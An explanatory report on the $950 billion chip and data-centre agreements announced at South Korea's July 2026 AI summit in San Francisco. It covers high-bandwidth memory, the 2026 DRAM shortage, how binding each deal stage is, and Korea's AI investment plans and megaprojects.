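# The $950 billion AI deals between South Korean and US companies, San Francisco, July 2026

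## Memory chips, AI data centres and supply agreements: the background

On 24 July 2026, South Korean President Lee Jae Myung hosted an AI summit in San Francisco, where his office announced that Korean companies and US technology firms had agreed to chip supply and manufacturing deals worth $950 billion over five years. Semiconductors from SK Group, the conglomerate that includes the memory maker SK Hynix, account for $750 billion of that, according to The Korea Times' *Korean, global tech firms agree on $950 bil. cooperation projects* (2026). Other agreements cover data centres, robots and software.

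### Why AI processors need their own kind of memory

A large language model is a very large set of numbers called weights. An AI accelerator (a processor built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs) has to fetch the weights from memory before it can calculate with them. When a user sends a question, the accelerator first processes the whole question in parallel, and its arithmetic speed limits the speed of this phase. It then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, reading the weights again for each one. *SlipStream* (2026), a paper on memory for GPUs, classes this second phase as memory-bound, meaning that the speed of the memory determines how fast the answer appears.

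If a model uses 200 gigabytes of weights for each token and the memory delivers 8,000 gigabytes a second, the system can read the weights at most 40 times a second. A single user therefore gets at most 40 tokens a second, however fast the processor is. Operators can produce more tokens in total by serving many users with each reading of the weights, but every open conversation also takes up memory, so they soon run out of space.

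The problem has grown because processors' arithmetic speed has risen faster than memory bandwidth, the amount of data that memory delivers per second. Engineers call this the "memory wall", a term used in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026).

Ordinary servers hold the data they are working on in DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) chips. These sit on plug-in modules a few centimetres from the processor, connected to it by a fairly small number of wires on the circuit board. To make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the manufacturer stacks up to 16 thin DRAM chips on a base chip that manages data traffic, and connects the layers with vertical wiring through the silicon. A packaging plant then mounts several stacks beside the accelerator on an interposer, a slab of silicon with far finer wiring than a circuit board can carry. Patooghy (2025), in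 *On the Thermal Vulnerability of 3D-Stacked High-Bandwidth Memory Architectures*, puts HBM's bandwidth at roughly ten times that of memory outside the package. HBM4, the generation shipping in 2026, has 2,048 data lines per stack, twice as many as its predecessor. At 8 gigabits a second per line, one stack delivers about 2,000 gigabytes a second.

Stacked chips trap heat, and an HBM4 stack holds only 36 gigabytes, according to *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference* (2026). A model of several hundred gigabytes therefore needs several accelerators, even when one could do the arithmetic. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* estimates that HBM also costs roughly three times as much to make as conventional DRAM.

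HBM4 also ties buyer and seller more closely. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) observes that memory makers have begun to tailor the base chip to a particular customer's accelerator, which turns them from commodity suppliers into design partners. A customer with a tailored part cannot easily switch supplier halfway through a product's life, so both sides have reason to plan several years ahead.

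### Why supply takes years to expand

A memory maker can raise output by moving to a finer manufacturing process, which fits more data on each silicon wafer, or by processing more wafers. Processing more wafers eventually requires new cleanrooms, the dust-free halls of a chip plant (a "fab"), which take years to build and equip. The Taiwanese research firm TrendForce, in *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026), expected suppliers to rely mainly on finer processes in 2026 and to add wafers only in small increments. SK Hynix took nine years to establish its main manufacturing cluster south of Seoul, its chairman said at an investment announcement in June (Kim, *South Korean tech giants will invest $518 billion in chip plants*, 2026). The research firm Counterpoint expects the industry's main new fabs to start production only in 2028, according to *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%*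 (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

HBM can be connected to a processor only through advanced packaging, and shortages of interposers and stacking capacity have repeatedly limited accelerator production, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. HBM also competes with ordinary memory for wafers. Two days before the summit, TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) warned that HBM was taking a growing share of wafer capacity and reducing the supply of server modules. The chips the Korean companies deliver in 2026 and 2027 must come almost entirely from plants that were already built, or well under construction, when Lee made his announcement.

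### The three manufacturers

SK Hynix and Samsung Electronics of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all HBM and most DRAM, which includes HBM. The HBM shares below come from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). The DRAM shares are by revenue and come from TrendForce figures in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026).

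| Company | HBM, Q2 2025 | HBM, Q2 2026 | DRAM, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 64% | 50% | 28.7% |
| Samsung Electronics | 15% | 33% | 37.8% |
| Micron | 21% | 18% | 20.6% |

SK Hynix was the largest HBM supplier at the time of the San Francisco deals, but its lead was shrinking. Counterpoint expects Samsung to overtake it in 2027, after customers responded well to Samsung's HBM4. The nearest competitor to the three largest memory makers is China's CXMT, which had 10% of the DRAM market in the second quarter of 2026 and is not listed in Counterpoint's HBM table.

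Samsung also runs a large foundry business, manufacturing chips that other companies design. It can therefore offer a customer both the processor and the memory beside it. This matters for its $200 billion partnership with the chip designer Broadcom, which Nam (2026) described in *Samsung, SK, Hyundai expand AI partnerships with Big Tech firms*.

### The shortage of 2026

Large customers negotiate contract prices for memory with the manufacturers, usually each quarter. According to TrendForce, contract prices for conventional DRAM rose 93% to 98% in the first quarter of 2026, and it forecast a further rise of 58% to 63% in the second. Compounded, those increases would make conventional DRAM a little over three times as expensive by mid-2026 as at the end of 2025. Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) reported that industry revenue rose from $97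 billion in the first quarter to nearly $155 billion in the second, while suppliers' stocks were at historic lows. TrendForce forecast a slower rise in contract prices, of 13% to 18%, for the third quarter.

The steep price rises in this surge came in ordinary memory. AI companies were putting more effort into running models than into training them, and AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, need conventional processors alongside the accelerators. TechInsights describes server designs moving from one conventional processor for every four GPUs towards one for every GPU, and each of those processors needs its own DRAM. HBM contract prices fell in 2026, partly because the older HBM3E generation became cheaper and HBM4 arrived late.

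By mid-2026 HBM was selling at close to the price of conventional DRAM despite costing three times as much to make. Manufacturers could earn more by using a spare wafer for ordinary server memory, so customers who wanted HBM for 2027 had good reason to secure it early. TechInsights and Counterpoint both expect HBM prices to rise. Any dollar total for five years of HBM therefore depends on the forecast price rise as well as the quantity of chips.

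Memory had by then become one of the largest costs of building AI. In August TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that DRAM and flash storage chips would take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, when total capital spending would rise another 50%. On these figures, memory spending would more than double in 2027 while spending on everything else fell by about a tenth. The cloud companies might well cut back before such a steep forecast came true.

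TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026) reported in July that a shortage of conventional processors had slowed server assembly and that US cloud companies were piling up memory they could not yet use. They kept buying because they expected supply to be tighter in 2027. TrendForce's first estimate was that the supply of server modules would grow only 15% to 20% that year, much more slowly than processor shipments. Some of the demand in mid-2026 was therefore stockpiling, which can stop quickly. PC and smartphone makers were also close to the limit of what they could pay, according to TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026).

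### The buyers, and what SK Group is

Nvidia designs the most widely used AI accelerators, which other companies manufacture, and buys the HBM that goes into them. Broadcom designs custom accelerators for customers, such as Google, that want an alternative to Nvidia's. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, rent out computing power from their own data centres. They buy server memory directly, buy accelerators with the HBM already inside, and design some accelerators themselves.

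Cherney and Yang (2026) report in *South Korea President Lee hosts US tech summit* that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, announced at the summit that the company had signed supply deals with both Samsung and SK Hynix. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a less obvious customer for a memory maker, since an AI developer would ordinarily leave such purchases to the companies that build its servers. Reuters had earlier reported that Anthropic was exploring designing its own chips.

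SK Group's chairman, Chey Tae-won, told the same audience that Nvidia, Broadcom, Anthropic and OpenAI all wanted far more memory than SK had anticipated. Chey was describing the order book of a company he runs. These customers' needs also overlap. Anthropic's models run partly on Nvidia accelerators, so both companies may be counting on the same stacks of HBM.

SK Group is a chaebol, a family-controlled Korean conglomerate. A chaebol's companies are legally separate, many with their own stock-market listings, and the founding family controls them through a chain of shareholdings. Chey is a nephew of SK's founder. SK Hynix makes memory chips, and SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, is moving into AI data centres. The two have different shareholders and separate accounts, so an agreement "with SK Group" becomes enforceable only when one of the member companies signs it.

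Nvidia and SK Group unveiled an initiative of more than $500 billion alongside the summit. SK Hynix would sell memory to Nvidia, and SK Telecom would fill a data centre with Nvidia's accelerators, which contain SK Hynix memory. Because money would flow both ways, the headline figure does not represent SK Hynix's sales.

### What a gigawatt of data centre means

Developers measure the size of an AI data centre by the electric power it can draw. One gigawatt (GW) is one billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The summit agreements included joint investment in data centres with 5 GW of capacity and 2 million GPUs, or 2,500 watts per GPU. The GPU uses only part of that power, and the rest goes to conventional processors, networking, cooling and power losses.

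The same ratio gives a rough estimate of the memory needed. If each GPU carries eight 36-gigabyte HBM4 stacks, a one-gigawatt site contains 3.2 million stacks, not counting ordinary server memory. But gigawatt figures usually describe a finished site, and a developer may open with a small fraction of the power and add the rest over several years.

### From a statement of intent to a sale

Companies can announce a deal at any stage from a first understanding to a delivered chip, and the same dollar figure means something different at each stage. The table shows what usually applies at each one, but companies often skip a stage, and a document's wording matters more than its title.

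| Stage | What the parties have to do | How either can get out |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding (MOU) | Usually nothing enforceable, apart from keeping the talks confidential | Drop the project |
| Letter of intent | Negotiate from the main terms it sets out; sometimes also refrain from dealing with rivals for a period | Let the negotiations lapse |
| Long-term supply agreement | The seller reserves capacity and the buyer takes set volumes over several years, as far as the terms bind them | Use whatever rights the terms give to reprice, defer or cancel |
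| Purchase order | Once the seller accepts it, deliver a stated product and quantity by a stated date, and pay the stated price | Cancel under the order's own terms, often for a fee |
| Delivery | The buyer pays for chips that meet the specification, and the seller records the revenue | Reject faulty goods |

A letter of intent can be quite specific without completing the deal. In January 2026 Micron signed an exclusive letter of intent to buy a fab site in Taiwan from the chipmaker PSMC for $1.8 billion in cash, according to I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*. The companies would ordinarily still have to sign a purchase contract before the site changed hands. With HBM, the customer also tests each new product with its own accelerator before ordering in volume, so a supplier that has a supply agreement but fails the test may ship nothing.

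Long-term supply agreements vary the most in how much of their announced value is binding. One might have an announced value of $100 billion over five years. If it contains only a forecast of the customer's needs, the seller can enforce only the purchase orders it has accepted, perhaps a few months' worth. If the price is fixed and the customer must pay for at least 70% of the volume whether or not it takes the chips (a "take-or-pay" clause), the seller can count on $70 billion. If the price instead follows the market and halves, the same clause secures only $35 billion.

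If a customer pays $10 billion in advance and the contract lets the seller keep it on default, a customer that backs out loses at least that much. The seller also has cash for equipment before the first delivery. Most prepayments count towards later purchases, so they bring payment forward without increasing the total.

Several US cloud companies signed multi-year memory supply agreements in the first half of 2026 that limited further price rises. TrendForce expected later increases to apply mainly to customers without such agreements and to purchases beyond the agreed volumes. By the fourth quarter, price ceilings covered nearly half of the volumes customers were buying. SK Hynix had signed earlier than its rivals, which Counterpoint's research director cited as one reason its share of DRAM revenue fell in the second quarter, according to ICT Business' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in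 2Q26*. The company had given up some income while prices were rising. Any benefit in return depends on whether its customers keep buying the agreed volumes when prices fall, and in July 2026 prices were still going up.

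## Korea's goal of becoming a top-three AI nation, 2025 to May 2026

Lee Jae Myung took office in June 2025. The first pledge of his campaign was to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. His predecessor, Yoon Suk Yeol, had already promised in September 2024 to reach the top three by 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Nation's Fate Hinges on AI... Committee as a Driving Force*. Lee's science ministry moved the date to 2030. In September 2025 Lee called the goal a "core survival strategy" for the country, as Financial News reported in *President Lee* (2025).

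### How the government measured "top three"

The government adopted the goal before deciding how to measure it. Bae Kyung-hoon, then the nominee for science minister, told reporters in June 2025 that the first step was to define "top three", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Bae Kyunghoon, Minister of Science Nominee* (2025). Bae hoped Korea would reach third place within two or three years, but warned that it would still be very far behind the United States and China.

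Ha Jung-woo, the president's senior secretary for AI, gave a fuller answer that December in an interview with The Asia Business Daily, *Korea Aims for Standalone Global No. 3*. Ha put Korea in a "third-place group" with Britain, France, Canada and Singapore, and argued that the performance of individual models was no longer enough to determine the ranking. Ha said it should also reflect energy supply, memory, GPUs, data centres, cloud services and industrial use, and in time AI's contribution to GDP and the use of Korean AI abroad. If Korea could not take third place alone, Ha added, an alliance of middle powers might take it together. The broad criteria and the option of sharing third place made the government's goal hard to miss.

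In February 2026 the National AI Strategy Committee approved an action plan with 99 tasks for ministries and 326 policy recommendations. The plan added the goal of leading the world in physical AI (AI that controls robots, vehicles and factory equipment) by 2030, according to Financial News' *Action Plan to Become a Top Three Global AI Power Kicks Off* (2026).

Ministers pointed to international rankings. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, credited Korea with five notable models in 2025, against 50 for the United States and 30 for China. Canada, France and Britain had one each, so Korea came third, up from fourth a year earlier. The Korea Times' *Korea ranks 3rd globally in key AI models* (2026) also reported the survey's criticisms of low private investment and a net outflow of AI specialists. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models,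 called Korea the "clear third". Bae replied that the country still had a long way to go before it could be satisfied, according to Money Today's *Bae Kyung-hoon on South Korea's 'Top 3' AI Status* (2026).

Korea reached third place in these two rankings well before 2030. In the Stanford ranking, however, it leads the next countries by only four models, and it produced a tenth as many as the United States. Prime Minister Kim Min-seok still described the top three as a goal in June 2026, Caixin reported in *韩国总理金民锡：韩国的目标是成为全球三大AI强国之一* (2026).

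### The 100 trillion won, the GPUs and Ulsan

During the campaign Lee pledged 100 trillion won for AI over five years, about $69 billion at the late-2025 rate of roughly 1,450 won to the dollar. The Strategist's *Lee Jae-myung’s AI aspirations for South Korea may be too ambitious* (2025) doubted that his government could find the money or the skilled people. Some reports, including Digital Watch's *South Korea unveils megagrowth plan with AI expressway and energy reform*, described the sum as a fund. In June 2025 the science ministry used the same figure for combined government and private investment. According to The Asia Business Daily's *"AI Highway" to Be Built Nationwide*, the ministry's own plan came to 16.1 trillion won over five years, about a sixth of the 100 trillion.

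The ministry also promised 50,000 advanced GPUs for universities, research institutes and small companies. It bought the first 13,000 with 1.46 trillion won from a supplementary budget, as 윤 reported in *[이재명 정부 1년]③'AI 3대 강국' 가시권 진입 성과...지속 가능한 생태계 구축은 과제* (2026). That is about 112 million won ($77,000) each, probably including servers and networking. At that price, all 50,000 would cost 5.6 trillion won, which the ministry could afford within its five-year plan.

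The first large data centre of the new government's "AI expressway", a national network of computing sites, was a private project in the industrial city of Ulsan. SK Group and AWS agreed to invest several trillion won together. They planned to have about 40 megawatts (MW) running by November 2027 and 103 MW by February 2029, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK and AWS to Build 100 MW Data Center in Ulsan*. SK Telecom and SK Ecoplant, the group's construction company, broke ground on 29 August 2025, Korea JoongAng Daily reported in *SK Group breaks ground on AI-only data center in Ulsan* (2025).

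### The OpenAI and Nvidia deals of October 2025

On 1 October 2025 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, met Lee and the chairmen of Samsung and SK at the presidential office. The two groups joined Stargate, OpenAI's programme for building data centres. OpenAI (2025) announced that Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix planned to raise production, "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month". Some newspapers reported the target as a sale. Maeil Business Newspaper's *Samsung, SK hynix to supply chips to OpenAI*, for example, said that the companies would supply up to 900,000 wafers a month by 2029.

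Four Samsung companies signed a letter of intent, according to The Korea Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix to supply chips for OpenAI’s $500 billion Stargate project*. The manufacturers had a production target, but OpenAI's announcement included no price or minimum purchase, so OpenAI could still buy as little as it liked.

The data centre agreements were weaker still. OpenAI signed an MOU with the science ministry to "evaluate opportunities", agreed with SK Telecom to "explore" a site, and agreed with three Samsung companies to "assess" others. The government expected two centres with an initial capacity of 20 MW, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Samsung SDS and SK Telecom set to start building data centres* (2026). That is about a fifth of the capacity SK and AWS had planned for Ulsan.

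Nvidia made the month's other large announcement on 31 October, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Gyeongju. According to NVIDIA (2025), Korea would add more than 260,000 of the company's GPUs. The government, Samsung, SK and Hyundai Motor Group would each take about 50,000, and the internet company Naver about 60,000. Korea was buying these GPUs, although Korean coverage often presented them as something the country had won, as in the headline *Korea secures 260,000 Nvidia GPUs for AI push*. At the price the state paid for its first 13,000, all 260,000 would cost about 29 trillion won, or $20 billion. In return, Nvidia offered priority in delivery, which was valuable while GPUs were scarce.

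Nvidia did not disclose financial terms, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Forges AI Deals With South Korea’s Biggest Companies* (2025). In its release, Nvidia said SK was "designing" a data centre that could hold 50,000 GPUs and Naver had "plans" to install its share. The release ended with a standard disclaimer to investors that such statements did not guarantee future performance.

### The tariff deal and the fear of losing investment

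While Lee was courting American technology companies, his government was negotiating over tariffs. At the end of July 2025 it agreed with the Trump administration on a 15% tariff on Korean goods instead of the 25% Trump had threatened. In return, Korea offered a $350 billion fund for projects in the United States. After Lee met Trump in Washington in August, Korean companies pledged a further $150 billion, as Bloomberg reported in *South Korea Kicks Off US Deals Bonanza After Trump, Lee Meet* (2025).

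The companies' business lobby gave no breakdown or timetable for the $150 billion. A presidential adviser had said the sum would include projects already announced, such as Samsung's chip plant in Texas, according to Free Malaysia Today's *South Korean firms pledge US$150 billion in US investments at summit*. At that stage, Lee's government wanted a non-binding agreement on how the $350 billion fund would work.

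The two governments published the details on 14 November 2025. Korea would invest $150 billion in US shipbuilding and $200 billion in other industries. Seoul said the $200 billion would be capped at $20 billion a year, so investing it all would take at least ten years. The United States would cut its tariff on Korean cars from 25% to 15% and give Korean chips terms "no less favorable" than those for comparable competitors, as AP reported in *Samsung and other South Korean firms pledge larger domestic investments*. The chip clause sets no maximum tariff, so Washington could still impose a high one on Korean memory, provided the competitors paid it too.

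Many Koreans worried that the big manufacturers would build in America instead of at home. Two days after the details came out, Lee met the heads of the largest groups and urged them to keep up their domestic spending. Samsung said it would invest 450 trillion won ($310 billion) in Korea over five years, including a new production line, due to start in 2028, at its Pyeongtaek complex. SK pledged at least 128 trillion won through 2028, and Hyundai 125 trillion won from 2026 to 2030.

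These pledges were company plans, not backed by any contract. Samsung would probably have built much of the new capacity anyway because memory was in short supply, so the pledges are poor evidence of how much investment Lee's meeting kept in Korea.

On 10 December the government presented a 700 trillion won plan for the chip industry. At the exchange rate AP had used a month earlier, that is about $480 billion, less than the figure in The Korea Times' *Korea unveils $534 bil. plan to lead global chip race* (2025). The state research programmes listed in the article add up to well under 1% of the total, and nearly all the rest would have to come from the chipmakers. The plan therefore probably includes much of what Samsung and SK had just pledged, so adding the figures together would count some plants twice.

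### Why the strategy came to rest on memory

The December plan was meant to make Korea less dependent on memory chips by developing AI processors, packaging and other parts of the industry, but Korea was already becoming more dependent on them. Lee's strategy had started with computing power and models, where Korea either depended on foreign suppliers, such as Nvidia for GPUs, or trailed far behind the leaders. In memory, Korean companies led the world, according to Stanford's survey.

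American companies came to Seoul largely for that memory. OpenAI's production target was 900,000 wafers a month, while its proposed Korean data centres were small. When Nvidia announced the GPU supply, it also confirmed that it was working with Samsung on HBM4, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia to Supply Over 250,000 GPUs to Korea*. Each side bought something from the other that it could not easily get elsewhere, which gave Lee bargaining power that Korean language models could not have given him.

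SK Hynix would supply HBM and SK Telecom would provide the data centres, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Forms Infrastructure Alliance with OpenAI*. Samsung had a wider role. Samsung Electronics would supply memory and use Nvidia's GPUs to improve its own chip production. Samsung SDS, the group's IT services company, would build data centres, including some in provinces where the government wanted more jobs.

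The memory shortage of 2026 made chips far more profitable. CNA reported in *South Korea's president vows to make bold AI investment* (2026) that by November demand for AI chips had lifted Korean exports and both companies' earnings. The government had never formally replaced its original strategy, but memory had become the part of it that made money.

### Which promises had been kept by mid-2026

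The government's own GPU purchases went fairly well. By June 2026 researchers and companies were using the first 13,000 GPUs, about a quarter of the promised 50,000, and the government had until the end of 2030 to obtain the rest. The National Assembly had also passed a promised law to ease data centre construction, according to The Asia Business Daily's *[AI Powerhouse Dream, Interim Report Card]①AIDC Special Act and GPU Procurement Positive*. Construction of a national computing centre for another 15,000 AI chips began only in August 2026 and was due to finish in 2028. Samsung SDS led the only consortium to bid for the centre, as 안 reported in *해남서 '국가AI컴퓨팅센터' 착공⋯AI고속도로 구축 본격화* (2026).

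The ministry said in May 2026 that its plan to obtain all 260,000 Nvidia GPUs by 2030 was going smoothly, according to Digital Today's *MSIT says it has laid groundwork for South Korea*, but it did not say how many the companies had installed. The 13,000 state GPUs make up 5% of the 260,000.

The Ulsan AI data center was under construction and roughly on schedule. In September 2026, SK and AWS still expected to open it in the second half of 2027. The first 40 MW had not started running, but SK's chairman, Chey, was by then discussing an expansion to nearly 900 MW, as Lee Gyu-lee reported in *SK chairman says Ulsan AI data center expansion nearing 900 megawatts* (2026).

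OpenAI's data centres were badly delayed. Bae told parliament in February 2026 that construction would start in March, but SK Telecom told Reuters the same day that the timing was still under review. In mid-April SK had yet to choose between two counties for its site, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'OpenAI-SK Joint Data Center'... Will Haenam or Jangseong Emerge as the Winner?*. In September the head of OpenAI's Korean office said the work was taking longer than expected because the company no longer needed the kind of data centre it had imagined a year earlier, a change that an MOU allows. 안's *삼성·SK와 짓는 '스타게이트 코리아'…오픈AI "예상보다 시간 걸려" [일문일답]* (2026) reports that there was still nothing to announce.

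The memory half of the OpenAI deal had not met OpenAI's needs either. Altman returned to Korea at the start of November 2026, still trying to secure enough chips, according to *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2026).

Samsung's 450 trillion won pledge runs for five years, and the Pyeongtaek line was not due until 2028, so mid-2026 was too early to judge the pledge. Samsung SDS has since started building one part of it, a 60 MW data centre in Gumi, after receiving municipal approval in August 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Samsung SDS begins construction of 60 MW AI data centre*. The project costs 427 billion won, about a thousandth of the pledge.

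The National AI Strategy Committee reported that 288 of its 326 action items were on plan in the first quarter of 2026 and the other 38 needed more work. But on 1 June its online dashboard listed 110 projects as close to or past their deadlines. Ha and the committee's vice-chairman had both left to run for parliament within a year of being appointed.

Companies and the government announced new plans before the earlier ones were due. On 7 June, SK Telecom and Nvidia announced plans for a gigawatt-scale AI cloud, with a first site in 2027 (NVIDIA, 2026). Experts warned against too much optimism about Nvidia's Korean deals, according to Park's *Dream factory* (2026). Three weeks after the SK Telecom announcement, Lee announced three megaprojects costing 1,558 trillion won, more than twice the cost of December's chip plan, according to Theresia's *Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap'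 industrial power* (2026).

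## The investment plan of June 2026

Lee presented the three megaprojects, for semiconductors, AI data centres and physical AI, at the presidential office in Seoul on 29 June 2026. The chairmen of Samsung and SK also spoke at the event and announced their own investment plans, which overlap heavily with the government's. Companies would pay for almost everything, while the state would provide infrastructure and faster permits. Some later reports date the plan to July, perhaps because ministers presented follow-up measures on 13 July. Several totals had already been reported by then, and the government was now citing about 957 trillion won in private investment, according to Financial News' *Top-Level Regulatory Exceptions for Semiconductor Mega-Zones* (2026).

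*Q&A로 보는 ‘3대 메가프로젝트’* (2026), a guide to the plan by the consultancy Samil PwC, has the most useful itemised list. The items add up to 1,461 trillion won, or $947 billion at the day's rate of about 1,543 won to the dollar. That is almost the same as the $950 billion from the San Francisco summit, but the match is a coincidence. The June figure is money that companies intend to spend in Korea, while the July figure is mainly for chips that Korean companies would make for American customers.

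| Part of the plan | Where | Trillion won | Who would build it | Target date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four memory fabs | Southwest (Gwangju and the Jeolla provinces) | 800 | Samsung, SK Hynix | Government aim: by the end of Lee's term in 2030 |
| HBM packaging | Chungcheong, south of Seoul | 81 | Samsung, SK Hynix | No separate date |
| AI data centres, first 8.4 GW | Ulsan, Donghae, Sejong and other regions | 550 | SK, GS, Naver | 2029 |
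| Research on next-generation chips | Nationwide | 30 | Government programme | Over 15 years |
| Physical AI | Saemangeum and the Daegu area | Not itemised | Hyundai Motor, Samsung and others | First humanoid robots on sale in 2028 |

### The chip plants

Samsung and SK Hynix would each spend 400 trillion won on two memory fabs in the southwest. Bae (2026) points out in *South Korea to pour 1,500 trillion won into non-capital regions* that the combined 800 trillion won is more than the government's annual budget of about 728 trillion. The average cost per fab would be 200 trillion won ($130 billion), compared with 150 trillion for each of the four that SK Hynix is building at Yongin, south of Seoul. SK Hynix's share covers production equipment as well as buildings, and chipmakers normally equip a large fab in stages over many years.

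The completion date is uncertain. Lee's chief of staff, Kang Hoon-sik, said the government wanted the four fabs finished within Lee's term and cited the example of Kumamoto, Japan, according to Caixin Global. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC built a fab there in about two years. Asia Media Centre's *OTR* (2026) gives the mid-2030s instead. SK Hynix said it would stage its spending according to market demand and board approvals, Reuters reported. The company's existing main cluster took nine years to establish. The companies might finish a first building by 2030, but the mid-2030s look more realistic for four working fabs.

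Older sites nearer Seoul will add capacity sooner. SK Hynix now plans to complete its fourth Yongin fab in 2033, 12 years earlier than previously planned. Samsung plans to finish its Yongin complex in 2040, seven years earlier than previously planned. At Pyeongtaek, Samsung will build the phases of its next plant, P5, at the same time instead of one after another, which should save three to four years. The industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, said the aim was to double memory capacity in the Seoul region within five years. For a US customer that agreed in July 2026 to buy chips for five years, most of any additional supply would come from Pyeongtaek and Yongin, and very little from the southwest.

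Chungcheong would become the main centre for HBM packaging. Samsung would spend 56 trillion won of the 81 trillion on plants in Cheonan and Onyang, and SK Hynix would presumably spend the remaining 25 trillion. Financial News' *A staggering 4,700 trillion won* (2026) reports that SK Hynix also plans to spend about 100 trillion won in Cheongju, also in Chungcheong, on HBM packaging and a new fab for NAND flash, the memory used for storage. Samsung has published only one end date, December 2040, which is for its whole domestic investment plan.

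The government also wants suppliers of chip materials, parts and equipment to cluster in the southeast. Busan would specialise in power semiconductors, the chips that control electric current in cars and machinery.

### What 8.4 gigawatts would cost

Three groups would develop the first 8.4 GW of data centres: SK with 5 GW, the energy and retail group GS with 2.4 GW, and Naver with 1 GW. *Pouring 1,000 trillion into the 'heart of AI'* (Han, 2026) lists SK's locations as Ulsan (1 GW), the southwest (1 GW), the central region (1 GW) and the area around Daegu (2 GW). GS has chosen an industrial complex in Donghae on the east coast, and Naver would build in Sejong and at least one other place. A second phase, led by SK Telecom, would add 10 GW by 2035 and bring the total to 18.4 GW. Korea's data centres had a total capacity of 2.57 GW in 2026, according to Samil PwC, so the new sites would have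 about seven times as much.

Little of the 8.4 GW is likely to be running by the end of 2029, although most reports give that year as the completion date for the first phase. The government aims to begin construction by the first half of 2028, according to Reuters, and Samil PwC says the sites will enter service in stages from 2029. GS has the most ambitious timetable, with 1.2 GW due by 2028 and the rest a year later. By comparison, SK and AWS allowed three and a half years from groundbreaking to reach 103 MW at Ulsan.

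The cost per gigawatt varies widely between the published figures.

| | Trillion won | GW | Trillion won per GW | $ billion per GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase, to 2029 | 550 | 8.4 | 65 | 42 |
| Second phase, to 2035 | At least 450 | 10 | At least 45 | At least 29 |
| SK's sites in both phases | 1,000 | 15 | 67 | 43 |
| GS's site in Donghae | 30 | 2.4 | 12.5 | 8 |

The second phase appears cheaper only because the government gave a rounded minimum. It expects cumulative investment of "more than" 1,000 trillion won by 2035, which leaves 450 trillion after subtracting the first phase. At the first phase's cost per gigawatt, the total would be about 1,200 trillion. SK's programme alone would account for 1,000 trillion, excluding any spending by GS and Naver.

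GS's figure is about a fifth of the average, probably because it covers land, buildings, power and cooling but not computers. Data centre developers often lease a finished building to a tenant that installs its own chips. The government's 550 trillion won almost certainly includes the chips. One gigawatt can power 400,000 GPUs at 2,500 watts each. At the price the state paid for its first 13,000, they would cost 45 trillion won. Adding GS's 12.5 trillion for the site gives 57 trillion, not far below the 65 trillion average.

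By this estimate, more than two-thirds of the investment would go to computing equipment. If the operators chose Nvidia's accelerators, much of that money would leave South Korea, although some would come back as payments to SK Hynix and Samsung for HBM. The government wants operators to prioritize AI chips from Korean designers such as FuriosaAI and Rebellions, which would keep more of the spending in the country.

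At the estimate's average cost per gigawatt, a fully equipped 2.4 GW site would cost about 157 trillion won. GS has announced 30 trillion, so tenants or partners would have to provide the other 127 trillion. SK Telecom does not expect to pay for all its sites either. It said in a regulatory filing that it was considering money from strategic partners, including global technology companies, and from overseas investors, Reuters reported. The 550 trillion won is therefore an estimate of what the data centres would cost, and the three groups have not committed to spending that much themselves.

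### Physical AI

The published lists include many targets for the physical AI project but no overall budget. The government wants Korea to lead the world in physical AI by 2030 and to be among the top three makers of AI robots. It plans to develop humanoid robots for ten industries and bring them to market in 2028, to place more than 1,000 industry-specific robots in workplaces each year, and to train 10,000 specialists over five years. It also plans to develop a Korean foundation model for robots, a general AI model that developers can adapt to different machines and tasks.

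Hyundai Motor would build a robot plant and a parts cluster at Saemangeum, an area of reclaimed land on the west coast. The government calls the plant a "robot foundry", by analogy with a chip foundry. Samsung plans to mass-produce humanoids in Gumi, near Daegu. Edaily reports that Samsung Electronics and Samsung SDS will spend 19 trillion won in the city, a sum that also covers a data centre.

Korea already has one of the highest densities of industrial robots in the world, according to Samil PwC. But it produces only 1% of the world's humanoids, against 86% for China and 4% for the United States, according to Yicai's *超4755万亿韩元！韩国押注争夺AI产业主导权* (2026). The government is aiming for 20%. To create an early market, the government would buy Korean humanoids for schools, the armed forces and disaster response. A thousand robots a year would be enough to test them in real workplaces, but a 20%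 share of a growing world market would require far larger orders from private companies.

### Why the totals differ

Reports of the same event gave totals from 1,350 trillion to 4,755 trillion won. The smaller totals cover the megaprojects, and the larger totals add up company plans that run as late as 2040.

| Total, trillion won | What it adds up |
|---|---|
| 1,350 ($880 billion) | Southwestern fabs (800) and the first 8.4 GW of data centres (550) |
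| 1,461 | The same, plus HBM packaging (81) and chip research (30) |
| 1,558 | Investment of all kinds in the southwest (896), Chungcheong (392) and the southeast (270) |
| 3,755 | Samsung Group (2,655) and SK Hynix (1,100) |
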